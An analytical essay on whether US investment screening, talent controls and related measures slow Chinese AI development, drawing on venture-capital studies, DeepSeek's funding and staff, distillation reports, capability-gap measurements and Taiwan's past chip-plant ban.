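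Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2024) say in a later summary, *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows*, that these results are correlations. A breakthrough could lead a country's companies both to invest in American start-ups and to do more research of their own. The economists partly tested for this by comparing the investing country with one that had not invested in the same field, and the results were similar. That test would still miss a government programme to catch up in one technology, which could raise both investment and patenting in a single country.

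The main difficulty in applying this study to outbound screening is that the knowledge flowed to the investor. The study supports the older American practice of screening foreign purchases in the United States. Applied directly to an American fund with a stake in a Beijing start-up, its findings would imply that the fund learns from the start-up. The study does suggest that part-ownership can carry technical knowledge between organisations, which is part of what defenders of screening need to show. But the investors were corporations with their own engineers, who could use what they learned and had something to teach, and most venture funds employ no such engineers.

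### American investors in foreign start-ups

Qiu's *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers* studies American venture funds that invested abroad between 2000 and 2017. Qiu looked at patents that a foreign start-up held before its first American investment, because the American fund could not have influenced them. After the investment, the chance that an American organisation would cite one of these patents in a given year rose by 3.5 percentage points, from about 19 per cent. Citations from third countries did not change, so the funds had probably not just picked patents that were about to become popular everywhere.

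The knowledge seems to have travelled through the funds' business contacts. The extra citations came mainly from American companies whose investors had done deals with the fund, while companies in the fund's home city showed no such increase. In one of Qiu's examples, the American fund Alta Partners invested in the Swedish drug company Biovitrum in 2005. Three years later Array BioPharma, an American company whose investors had worked with Alta, became the first in the United States to cite a Biovitrum patent on a way of joining chemical rings.

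Qiu's results suggest that a fund without a laboratory can still carry technical knowledge from one company to another. The same contacts could presumably carry American knowledge to a Chinese start-up, but Qiu did not measure what the start-ups learned. Qiu measured knowledge flowing to the United States, so a ban on investing in Chinese AI companies would deprive American companies of some knowledge, as well as depriving investors of profits.

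In *Foreign investors and domestic company growth*, Hellmann, Montag and Tåg (2019) studied what start-ups gain from foreign investors by following 868 venture-backed Swedish companies between 1998 and 2012. In the four years after a round that included an American fund, a company employed 28 to 35 per cent more people than its other characteristics would predict, or four or five more people for the median company of 13 employees. Companies with American backing were also more likely to raise further money, but no more likely to be sold or listed on a stock exchange.

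The Swedish result lends some support to screening because Sweden has many capable investors of its own. But the comparison group includes years in which a company raised no money, so part of the growth may have come from the money itself rather than from having American investors.

Studies of China disagree on whether foreign venture investment makes a successful exit (a sale or stock market listing that lets investors cash out) more likely. *Foreign VCs and venture success* (Humphery-Jenner and Suchard, 2013) examined 4,753 Chinese companies and found that a foreign venture investor did not by itself significantly raise the chance of one, although the chance rose when the foreign fund worked with a partner. *The Benefit of Cross-Border Investments in the Chinese Emerging Venture Capital* (Bertoni and colleagues, 2022) examined 14,618 Chinese companies that received investment between 2007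 and 2016 and found that foreign investment significantly raised the chance.

An exit is also a poor measure of expertise. A company can list successfully because its investor knows the right bankers, and some foreign investors in China seem to have helped in this way. *Foreign venture capitalists and the internationalization of entrepreneurial companies* (Humphery-Jenner and Suchard, 2013) found that Chinese companies with foreign venture investors were more likely to list abroad, and to use a top lawyer, banker or accountant when they did. *Do Local and International Venture Capitalists Play Well Together?* (Chemmanur, Hull and Krishnan) found across several countries that companies did best with a mixture of foreign and local investors, perhaps because each group supplied something the other could not.

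The closest evidence on technology is a doctoral thesis by Zhao, which found that foreign venture investors increased the number of patents obtained by the companies they funded and how often others cited those patents. The thesis adjusts for the possibility that investors choose companies that are already inventive, but the adjustment depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Patents are also a weak guide to frontier AI, where companies keep many training methods secret instead of patenting them. None of these studies measured whether an investor helped anyone train a better language model.

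The research therefore better supports the claim that American investors help a foreign company grow than the claim that they teach its engineers. Growth can still matter for AI, because a company that hires faster and raises its next round sooner can run more experiments. But many experienced investors can offer this kind of help.

### How much American money went into Chinese AI

In 2023, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET counted American investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. They found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals, about 17 per cent of all the deals those companies made, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *US investors poured billions into Chinese AI firms*. The rounds these investors joined totalled $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of the money Chinese AI companies raised. About 91 per cent of the American deals came at the venture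 stage, when investors' help matters most.

The $40.2 billion is the total size of the funding rounds that included American investors, though it is often mistaken for the amount Americans invested. CSET's researchers took their data from Crunchbase, a commercial database that usually lists the size of a whole round but not how much each investor contributed. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round and Chinese investors supplied the rest, the full $100 million was added to the total. The American share could have been most of the $40.2 billion or a small part of it.

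The House Select Committee found that the five American venture firms it examined had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies working on AI or other critical technologies, or linked to the Chinese military or to repression in Xinjiang (Fox Business' *US VC firms investing billions in Chinese AI, military and tech firms*). This figure covers more industries than CSET's but far fewer investors, so one cannot be subtracted from the other.

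The type of investor matters as well as the amount invested. GGV Capital, a venture firm, took part in 43 of the 401 deals, more than any other American investor. Qualcomm's investment arm took part in 13 and Intel's in 11. The chipmakers resemble the corporations that Akcigit and colleagues studied because they employ engineers who know how to make AI run well on particular hardware. GGV was better placed to help a founder hire executives or find customers.

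American investment had fallen steeply before the Treasury Department's rules took effect. The South China Morning Post's *US dollars exit China's VC market, ending 2-decade marriage* (2024) reports that foreign capital in Chinese venture deals of all kinds fell by 60 per cent in 2023, to $3.7 billion, a tenth of its 2021 peak. President Biden signed his order in August 2023, and some investors probably left in anticipation of the rules. But China's economy had also weakened, and Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system* reports that since about 2020 Beijing has insisted on Chinese ownership of strategic technology companies. The fall since 2021 is therefore a poor measure of what screening achieved. It also left fewer American deals for the rules to stop.

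The largest firms also split up. Sequoia Capital announced in June 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese and Indian businesses, and the Chinese business became an independent firm called HongShan. GGV announced a split that September. Its American half became Notable Capital, and its Asian half, based in Singapore, became Granite Asia.

Splitting a firm removes American owners from future deals but removes little of the expertise. Much of the help that Sequoia and GGV gave Chinese founders came from Chinese and Singaporean partners who knew the local engineers and customers. Those partners kept their contacts and experience and continued investing under new firm names. The Treasury Department's rules still bind an American at HongShan or Granite Asia, but usually not a Chinese colleague abroad.

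The department's hundred or so notices show that some American investment in Chinese AI continued after January 2025, and Benchmark Capital backed Manus that year. The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country’s AI Prowess Rises* describes venture capitalists who have cut their Chinese investments but still spend weeks in the country meeting founders. A visitor who never invests may still give a founder useful advice, but has little reason to follow up.

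### Company laboratories

An American company that runs a laboratory abroad can pass on far more expertise than a venture fund can, because local researchers work beside experienced colleagues every day for years. Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory, now called Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998. In 2015, four researchers there, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, introduced residual networks, which are neural networks with shortcuts that let information skip layers. These shortcuts make it possible to train much deeper networks, and large language models still use them.

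Of the four, Zhang and Sun moved to the Chinese image-recognition company Megvii, Ren helped found Momenta, a Chinese developer of self-driving software, and Kaiming He joined Facebook's AI laboratory in the United States. Tang Xiaoou, an earlier member of the Beijing laboratory, led its visual computing group before he co-founded SenseTime, which became one of China's best-known AI companies. These people had learned to choose research problems and run experiments, and they could teach others to do the same.

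These researchers' careers are much stronger evidence of skill transfer than a fund's presence in a financing round, because the researchers did the technical work themselves and then took what they knew to Chinese employers. Nobody knows how they would have developed without Microsoft. They were already exceptional, and some would have trained at good universities or another company.

The laboratory also helped American AI. Microsoft's researchers published the method, so anyone could use it, and one of its inventors moved to the United States. A rule that stopped the laboratory from opening would have denied Chinese engineers some training, but it might also have delayed a method that the whole field uses.

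Investment screening comes closest to restricting research when it applies to company laboratories. The proposed ban on new American AI laboratories in China might slow the spread of expertise more than a ban on venture deals, because laboratories teach more than venture investors do. It would work slowly, since training researchers takes years, and it would not affect the people Microsoft's laboratory has already trained or the students they have taught since.

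### DeepSeek without outside investors

DeepSeek became one of China's leading AI developers without any American investors, and it had no outside investors for its first three years. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and paid for it through High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had also started. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade shares and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale. DeepSeek therefore began with money, computing power and engineers who knew how to run large clusters of chips.

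In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, worth more than $7 billion, with the Chinese internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the largest outside backers (Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). It needed the money because computing was becoming more expensive and competition for AI researchers had grown. Yang (2026), in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives the terms:

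- Liang put in 20 billion yuan of the total of more than 50 billion, twice as much as Tencent.
- Most investors bought into partnerships that Liang manages, and received no votes in DeepSeek.
- Only a state fund for the AI industry, which committed 1 billion yuan, invested directly and received voting rights.
- Investors must hold their shares for five years.
- DeepSeek's managers check who stands behind each investing fund, to keep out unwelcome investors.

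A company that wanted its investors' guidance would be unlikely to choose these terms. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that DeepSeek would keep pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

DeepSeek shows that a Chinese company can get close to the frontier without help from foreign investors. But its founder owned a successful hedge fund with its own chips. Few founders do, so other companies may still benefit from such help. A team leaving a university with a good idea and no money may need someone to find its first customers and persuade experienced engineers to join. However, screening can delay China's most advanced capabilities only if it delays the country's strongest developers, and DeepSeek had no American investor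 to remove.

### Chinese money and Chinese help

Chinese investors could replace most of the American money. China's AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan, or about $45 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). That is more than the total raised over seven years in all the rounds where CSET found an American investor.

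Not every company that wants the money gets it. China Money Network's *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026), a summary of an opinion article in Fortune, argues that Chinese AI start-ups are short of finance compared with their American rivals, which received more than $380 billion in venture funding between 2023 and 2026. It also says that state funds tend to favour later-stage companies. Funding can also fall quickly. Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Investment Cools in Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that, among companies building AI for robots and other machines, 25 funding rounds exceeded 1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, but only two did between the start of October and mid-November. A young company that needs money during such a slowdown might struggle to replace an American fund, even in a country with plenty of capital.

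The Chinese state has become a more important investor. Government-linked firms took part in about 16 per cent of Chinese funding rounds in the first quarter of 2025, up from less than 5 per cent a decade earlier, according to KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns*. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) tested whether state funds keep investing when private ones retreat, by comparing Chinese manufacturing industries that were more and less exposed to the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019. In the more exposed industries, a private fund's chance of investing fell by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.6 per cent. A state-backed fund's chance fell by 0.7 points, compared with an average of 3.7 per cent.

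State funds therefore steadied the market after a shock from abroad, but the shock was a tariff, not a ban on investment. Chen and colleagues also left out funds that invest in dollars, which an American ban affects most directly. In the exposed industries, state funds took part in fewer first rounds and concentrated on later ones, especially for companies with more patents, so an unproven start-up would have had more trouble finding a replacement investor.

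State funds may also be worse at giving advice. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which government funds investing alone often did little for innovation or growth, possibly because they lacked expertise or had to serve political aims. China has tried to solve this problem by hiring experts. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* describes a system in which the state supplies the money but professional fund managers choose the companies and look after them. A private manager in Shanghai can therefore give a start-up the same advice whether the fund's money is American or Chinese.

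Many of those managers learned the trade from foreigners. *The venture capital lifecycle* (2025), an article on the industry's history, describes how foreign investors helped to build Chinese venture capital and passed their knowledge to local partners. IDG Capital, which put 3 billion yuan into DeepSeek, began in the 1990s as the Chinese venture business of an American publisher. By 2020, founders who had returned from abroad were already relying far more on domestic funds than on dollar funds, according to *China’s Experience in Building a Venture Capital Sector*. A ban can stop new help from America, but experienced Chinese investors will keep the knowledge they already have. The House Select Committee made the same point about past transfers ("This bell cannot be unrung", quoted in The Washington Times, 2024) when arguing for screening.

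A Chinese technology company may give a start-up better technical advice than an American venture fund would. Tencent and Alibaba both train large language models and employ engineers who know which methods work. In its 2024 financial year, Alibaba bought about a third of Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Such investors can also offer computing power. But they are less able to introduce a start-up to American customers or to scientists who have never worked in China, and a founder may hesitate to share plans with an investor that sells competing models.

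### Investors from other countries

Gulf investors have already helped finance Chinese AI. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested in Zhipu (Z.ai). Gulf funds have ample money and can open markets in their region. They have less experience building AI companies than the leading American funds, though they can hire people who have it.

Asian investors can supply more of the missing help. SoftBank of Japan backed SenseTime and ByteDance in 2018 through its Vision Fund, whose largest outside investor was Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Granite Asia can offer much of what GGV once did, because some of the same partners run it. If Beijing continues its reported efforts to keep American capital out of Chinese AI companies, founders will have another reason to approach these investors first.

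Allied governments have moved more slowly than the United States. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that EU member states review their investors' deals outside the Union in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to the start of 2021. The review is meant to establish whether European investors pass on sensitive technology, and it covers venture capital and joint ventures as well as ordinary acquisitions. The recommendation is not binding and does not ask governments to block any deals. The Commission asked for full reports by 30 June 2026 so that it could judge whether Europe needed a stronger policy.

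Luong (2024), who helped compile CSET's count, gave similarly cautious advice in Washington, urging the United States to define its programme carefully and track venture investment in Chinese AI with its allies. The United States instead banned some deals while its partners were still collecting information. In October 2026 Rhodium Group reported concern at the Treasury Department that the new biotechnology rules would restrict American drug companies while European and other foreign firms remained free to invest.

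The United Kingdom has relied on its National Security and Investment Act of 2021. Parliament designed the act mainly to examine purchases of British companies and assets, but ministers can also use it in some outward deals, such as when a British company moves sensitive technology into a joint venture abroad. The act does not cover an ordinary British investment in a Beijing start-up that has no British business. Japan's foreign exchange law has long required advance notice of outward investment in a few industries, such as weapons, but the list was not designed for AI. Among Asian governments, Taiwan has gone much further and has screened its companies' investments in China for decades.

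Allied rules would matter most for help that Chinese investors cannot provide, such as introductions to customers and scientists in Europe or Japan. They would also need a definition of AI that investors in different countries could apply the same way. If the United States banned investment in all AI while another country banned investment only in the largest models, a fund could often use an office in that country to make investments the United States prohibits, provided that no American directed them.

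### How long a delay could investment screening cause?

The size of the delay depends on how much time an investor's help would save, how much of that help the rule blocks, and how much of the blocked help others supply. As an illustration, suppose that American investors would save a start-up two months, and that screening blocks half of their help. The start-up is then delayed by one month. If other investors make up half of what it lost, the delay falls to about two weeks. In symbols,

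delay = s × b × (1 − r),

where s is the number of months saved by American help, b is the share that screening blocks, and r is the share of the blocked help that others replace.

| Illustrative case | Months saved (s) | Share blocked (b) | Share replaced (r) | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example with no replacement | 2 | 50% | 0% | 1 month |
| The same, with half replaced | 2 | 50% | 50% | 2 weeks |
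| Assumptions favourable to screening | 6 | 90% | 25% | 4 months |
| Assumptions unfavourable to screening | 1 | 50% | 80% | 3 days |

None of these values comes from a measurement, and the formula treats all help as equally valuable, although one introduction may matter more than a year of board meetings. The research on start-up growth gives some reason to think that s is above zero for young companies. Chinese investors' wealth and experience suggest that r is high for money and ordinary business advice, but it may be low for contacts in the United States.

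Delaying one start-up may also delay China by less, or not at all. Suppose a start-up with an American investor would reach some capability at the start of month 10, and screening delays it by a month. If DeepSeek, which has no American investor, would reach the same capability halfway through month 10, screening delays China by only two weeks. If DeepSeek would have been first anyway, screening does not delay China's first success at all.

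## Does AI expertise depend on people, or on papers and released models?

DeepSeek had no American investors in its early years, so whatever it learned from American AI came through other channels. Limits on hiring, study and close partnerships can slow Chinese labs if they learn mainly from people who have worked at the frontier, but will achieve little if the labs learn mainly from papers, released models and the outputs of other companies' models.

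### Chinese researchers in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI. The ten also included another founder, two senior managers at large technology companies and five professors at leading universities. Yang counts as only one person in a retention rate, so a country can keep nearly nine researchers in ten and still lose a lot of expertise. But in 2019 nobody could have known which of the hundred would start a leading AI company. A rule strict enough to keep Yang from leaving would have had to apply to the other 99 too, most of whom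 stayed without one.

The sample comes from 175 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. It includes only 100 people, so the true share who returned to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 17 per cent. It also misses everyone who arrived after 2019, as well as the engineers who keep training runs stable, because they seldom publish at such conferences. Sheehan and Zhuang classified employers by headquarters, so a Chinese researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could count as someone who had stayed in the United States.

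Controls on departing researchers could also affect only a shrinking share of the field. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, Chinese institutions' share of the sampled authors rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. More of China's best researchers now seem to stay in the country from the start.

### Where DeepSeek's staff trained

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two papers and found similar results. Of 271 authors, 145 had only been at Chinese institutions, and 80 had an American affiliation.

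In the 2025 study, the authors with American experience had about twice as many citations as the average, so they may matter out of proportion to their number. But they were not especially common in DeepSeek's core team, the 31 people who worked on all five papers. Of the 28 with usable records, only eight had been at an American institution.

These figures are less reliable than they look. They come from OpenAlex, a research catalogue that relies partly on software to decide which papers belong to which author, and many Chinese researchers share a name. The study's list of American affiliations includes the drug company Pfizer, a children's hospital in Boston and a charity for infants, all unlikely affiliations for DeepSeek engineers. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although published profiles describe a career spent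 in China. The catalogue has probably merged some researchers who share a name, which would exaggerate the number with American experience.

Other gaps could bias the number the other way. The catalogue would not show that someone took a master's degree in California if they published nothing there. Author lists also omit people the company chose not to name and include some who did no research. On the V3 report, 47 of the 197 authors worked only in data annotation, business or compliance. Because the study classifies institutions by location, it would probably count years at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as purely Chinese training, while Sheehan and Zhuang could count the same person as American talent.

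Most of DeepSeek's staff probably learned their skills in China. They may still rely heavily on tacit knowledge gained by working beside experienced colleagues, but if those colleagues are in Hangzhou or Beijing, no American rule can separate them. Controls on people can limit the spread of tacit knowledge only when it still has to cross a border.

### How quickly others reproduced reasoning models

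A reasoning model works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known one, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. The R1 paper's abstract, which Zegart and Johnston reprint, reports results on reasoning tasks comparable to those of a version of o1 that was then five weeks old.

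DeepSeek could not have copied o1's method from a paper, because OpenAI had not published one. DeepSeek was already working on the problem, and in February 2024 it had published a paper describing the reinforcement-learning algorithm that R1 uses. The four months between o1 and R1 were therefore not just the time OpenAI's knowledge took to reach Hangzhou. OpenAI's o1 may have helped DeepSeek mainly by showing that the approach worked at scale.

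DeepSeek did publish its own method. It first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it worked examples. R1-Zero learned to reason, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the engineers began with a small set of examples and trained in several stages. Within a week, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the central effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, using about $30 of computing. In early March, Alibaba released a reasoning model it described as comparable to R1, though it had previewed that model before R1 came out.

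This case suggests that a published method can be reproduced on a small scale in days, and that a well-prepared lab needs a few months at most to match a rival's model. It is little evidence about badly prepared labs. The R1 paper was available everywhere, yet nearly all the strongest models still come from the United States and China. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, thinks Europe has the money and the talent but has shown no real interest in competing. Labs elsewhere may also lack chips, or a paper may be most useful to people who already have most of the expertise needed to write it.

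### What a released model discloses

DeepSeek's V3 report gives the model's design, the amount of text it trained on and the 2.788 million hours of chip time it used. DeepSeek released the weights but not the training text, and the report includes little about failed experiments.

The famous cost of training V3 shows how much such a report can leave out. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed,

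2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million.

DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite outside estimates that put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. The $5.6 million is roughly what the run would cost a team that already knew exactly what to do. DeepSeek would have spent much of the rest working that out, and a team that reads its report saves only part of that expense.

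American frontier labs disclose much less. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only four were fully open source, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models or training data. A foreign rival therefore has to rely more on recruits, theft or the models' output.

A user who only wants a model's capability does not need the expertise to build one. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that developers in both countries borrow from each other, with prominent American developers now building products on Chinese open models. An army or a police force can also download an open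 model, so delaying a country's developers does not necessarily delay its government.

### What distillation transfers

In February 2026, Anthropic said that teams linked to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts. It reported larger-scale activity in September. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, points out that these are Anthropic's own findings and that nobody can yet say how much distillation improved any Chinese model.

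In September, the FBI and two other US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

Distillation can transfer a model's working methods, which papers usually leave out. 祁 argues that the most valuable material is now the record of how a model reached its answer, rather than the answer itself. Such a record shows how the model read a large program, found the fault, ran tests and changed its plan when they failed. A student model that trains on thousands of these records learns how to repair software, but its makers do not learn how Anthropic trained Claude.

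scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the pace of progress. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese labs' scores on one index have risen faster than American labs' scores, which would fit a large increase in copying. It would also fit several other explanations that scaling01 lists. Following is easier than leading, public tests are easy targets for training, and the comparison featured the two fastest-improving Chinese labs.

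### The measured gap in late 2026

The latest comparison is an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines scores on many tests into one number. In early December 2026, according to 祁, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47.

The gap had looked far smaller in July. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put the earlier Kimi K3 third in the world, within three points of the leader, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the race as reset overnight. But in late October Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding harder reasoning, scientific research, realistic software engineering and more tests that developers cannot see in advance. The Kimi model that ranked twelfth on the new version had ranked fourth on the old one. Much of the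 apparent change therefore comes from the new tests, although they may measure the models' abilities better.

Scores do not convert directly into months. A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which can only be forecast. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported a backward-looking gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate as a percentage.

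| Measurement | Method | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Nine tests in five fields, two of them kept from developers | DeepSeek V4 about 8 months behind |
| scaling01, July 2026, looking backward | Preliminary score on Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| scaling01, July 2026, looking forward | Chinese trend, projected to the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | About 11 months from that model's release in April |
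| Bloomberg Intelligence, autumn 2026 | Difference in performance | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Revised index | 65 points against 47 |

The gap also depends on the task. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the best recent models in cyber tests, although it led a public ranking for building web pages. The cyber result matters more to a government worried about attacks on its networks.

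None of these measurements shows how a Chinese lab caught up. A model released five months after its American rival gets the same score whether its makers read a paper, hired an engineer, trained it on the rival's answers or found the method themselves. Release dates also understate the gap when a US lab holds back its strongest model.

To find out how much each route matters, someone would have to close one and leave the others alone. American companies are now trying to block distillation, but a sudden slowdown in China would not by itself show that distillation had mattered. Washington tightened its chip rules in the same months, and American labs began to get more research help from their own AI. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through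 smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning researchers. They single out distillation because its effect may be large and American companies could do something about it.

### Separating expertise from chips

A lab can know everything its rival knows and still trail because it has fewer chips. Suppose two labs learn every new method at the same moment, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. If the leader has R times as much computing, and neither lab adds any, the follower's delay in years is

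lag = log R / log g.

If the leader has twice the computing power (R = 2) and methods improve threefold each year (g = 3), the lag is 0.63 years, or between seven and eight months. Chips alone could then account for all of Epoch AI's seven-month average. If both labs also tripled their computing power each year, the lag would fall to just under four months. The inputs are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a capability gap is poor evidence of an expertise gap.

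Chinese labs may be ahead in some kinds of expertise. An analyst told Osmonbekov that, with less computing power available, they had found ways to run attention with about a tenth of the computation. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to all the others, and it takes a lot of computation when the text is long.

Over time, a shortage of chips limits what engineers can learn. A lab that can run only a few large experiments gets less practice in judging which ideas will work at scale. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research institute, told China Daily that domestic chips often use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models. This work teaches them more about Chinese chips than about training better models.

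### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now do some of the work that used to require experienced researchers. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. 祁 recounts that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that its release could speed up other developers. If that is right, some of the company's most valuable know-how can be written down.

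According to 祁, OpenAI has begun to test its models on real AI research work, such as writing training code, designing experiments and debugging models. 祁 adds that a stronger coding agent could help researchers find out why a training run failed. This diagnosis depends heavily on tacit skill, so a lab with a good enough agent would rely less on the few engineers who have that skill.

Chinese labs can use their own models in this way too. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched the best American model at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Its developer planned to release the weights. A company that once had to recruit a specialist for this work may soon be able to download a model with much of the same skill, so controls on people will matter less for such tasks.

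As AI automates parts of research, people could matter more for the work that remains. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, eight for coding and experiments and two for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks, and human judgement takes up most of that time. People still set the direction of research and decide which experiments get computing power, so the few who do this well become more valuable to any lab that can hire them.

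It is uncertain how soon AI will take over that work too. OpenAI's data showed that its researchers' spending on the company's coding agent had been doubling every month. Discussing the data in September on Lambert's (2026) podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, JS Denain of Epoch AI said he did not think the published figures were strong evidence that AI progress would soon sustain itself. METR's November report has since strengthened the case that the acceleration is real, though it does not show that AI can do without human researchers.

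祁 worries that a lead in capability will turn into a lead in research speed, because the best models will help to build their successors. Suppose a Chinese lab starts five months behind and keeps to the old pace while its American rival moves 1.9 times as fast. A year later, the Chinese lab would be where its rival was about eight months earlier, and it would need almost 16 months to reach its rival's current level. The Chinese lab would also use AI in its research, though, so the gap would probably grow more slowly.

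An advantage that comes from using a lab's unreleased models is harder to carry abroad than a training method. An engineer who leaves an American lab keeps her judgement but loses access to those models. If they did most of her coding and monitoring, she may be much less productive in her new job.

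## What controls on semiconductor engineers and investment achieved

Semiconductors are the closest comparison for today's US investment rules and the proposed controls on people, because governments have tried for decades to keep chip engineers' knowledge out of China, and Taiwan has screened its companies' investments there for most of that time. However, a chip engineer who changes employers leaves behind even more of what she needs for her work than an AI researcher does, because she can do little without machines that only a few companies own.

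Chipmakers count their progress in generations, each with smaller features than the last, so that more fit on a chip. In 2002 the leading factories were moving from 0.18 to 0.13 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Later generations are named in nanometres, such as 28, 14 and 7.

### Taiwan's ban on chip plants in China

Taiwanese law banned technology transfers to China until the early 1990s, but companies often got round it by investing through Hong Kong, according to Muggah's *With China seeking AI dominance, Taiwan’s efforts to slow neighbor’s access* (2024). President Lee Teng-hui's government then allowed more investment, with extra checks on advanced technology and on deals above $50 million, but still forbade chip plants. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Rethinking Taiwan’s Investment Security Strategy* attributes the rules mainly to officials' economic fears that manufacturers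 would leave for China's cheap labour and "hollow out" the island.

Richard Chang founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in Shanghai in April 2000. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's chip champion*, Chang grew up in Taiwan and had spent two decades building factories for Texas Instruments, and many of SMIC's engineers also came from Taiwan. SMIC began installing equipment in August 2001 and had qualified production by December, according to SemiWiki.

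The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, thought this was suspiciously fast and sued SMIC in 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its former employees and had asked some of them for trade secrets. SMIC settled the case in 2005 for $175 million, according to IT World Canada's *China’s SMIC settles lawsuits with TSMC for US$175M*. It later agreed to pay another $200 million in a second settlement, which TSMC (2009) said covered misused trade secrets and a breach of the first settlement.

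Taiwan's government did less. In 2005 it fined Chang NT$5 million, about $160,000, for investing in SMIC without permission, and ordered him to withdraw his money. An analyst told the Taipei Times (2005) that the penalty would be hard to enforce against a US citizen. Chang later won his case, according to Sung and Lam's *SMIC Chang won in China investment fine settlement*.

Taiwan's ban delayed TSMC more than it delayed China. Taiwan relaxed the ban early in 2002, and TSMC applied that September to build a plant in Shanghai. It planned to start production in late 2004, three years after SMIC had begun making chips there. RAND researchers reported in 2004 that SMIC was about one generation behind TSMC. SMIC had raised its money from international investors, including Goldman Sachs, so it did not need a Taiwanese company to pay for its factory. The ban may have helped SMIC by keeping TSMC,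 its strongest competitor, out of Shanghai while SMIC grew.

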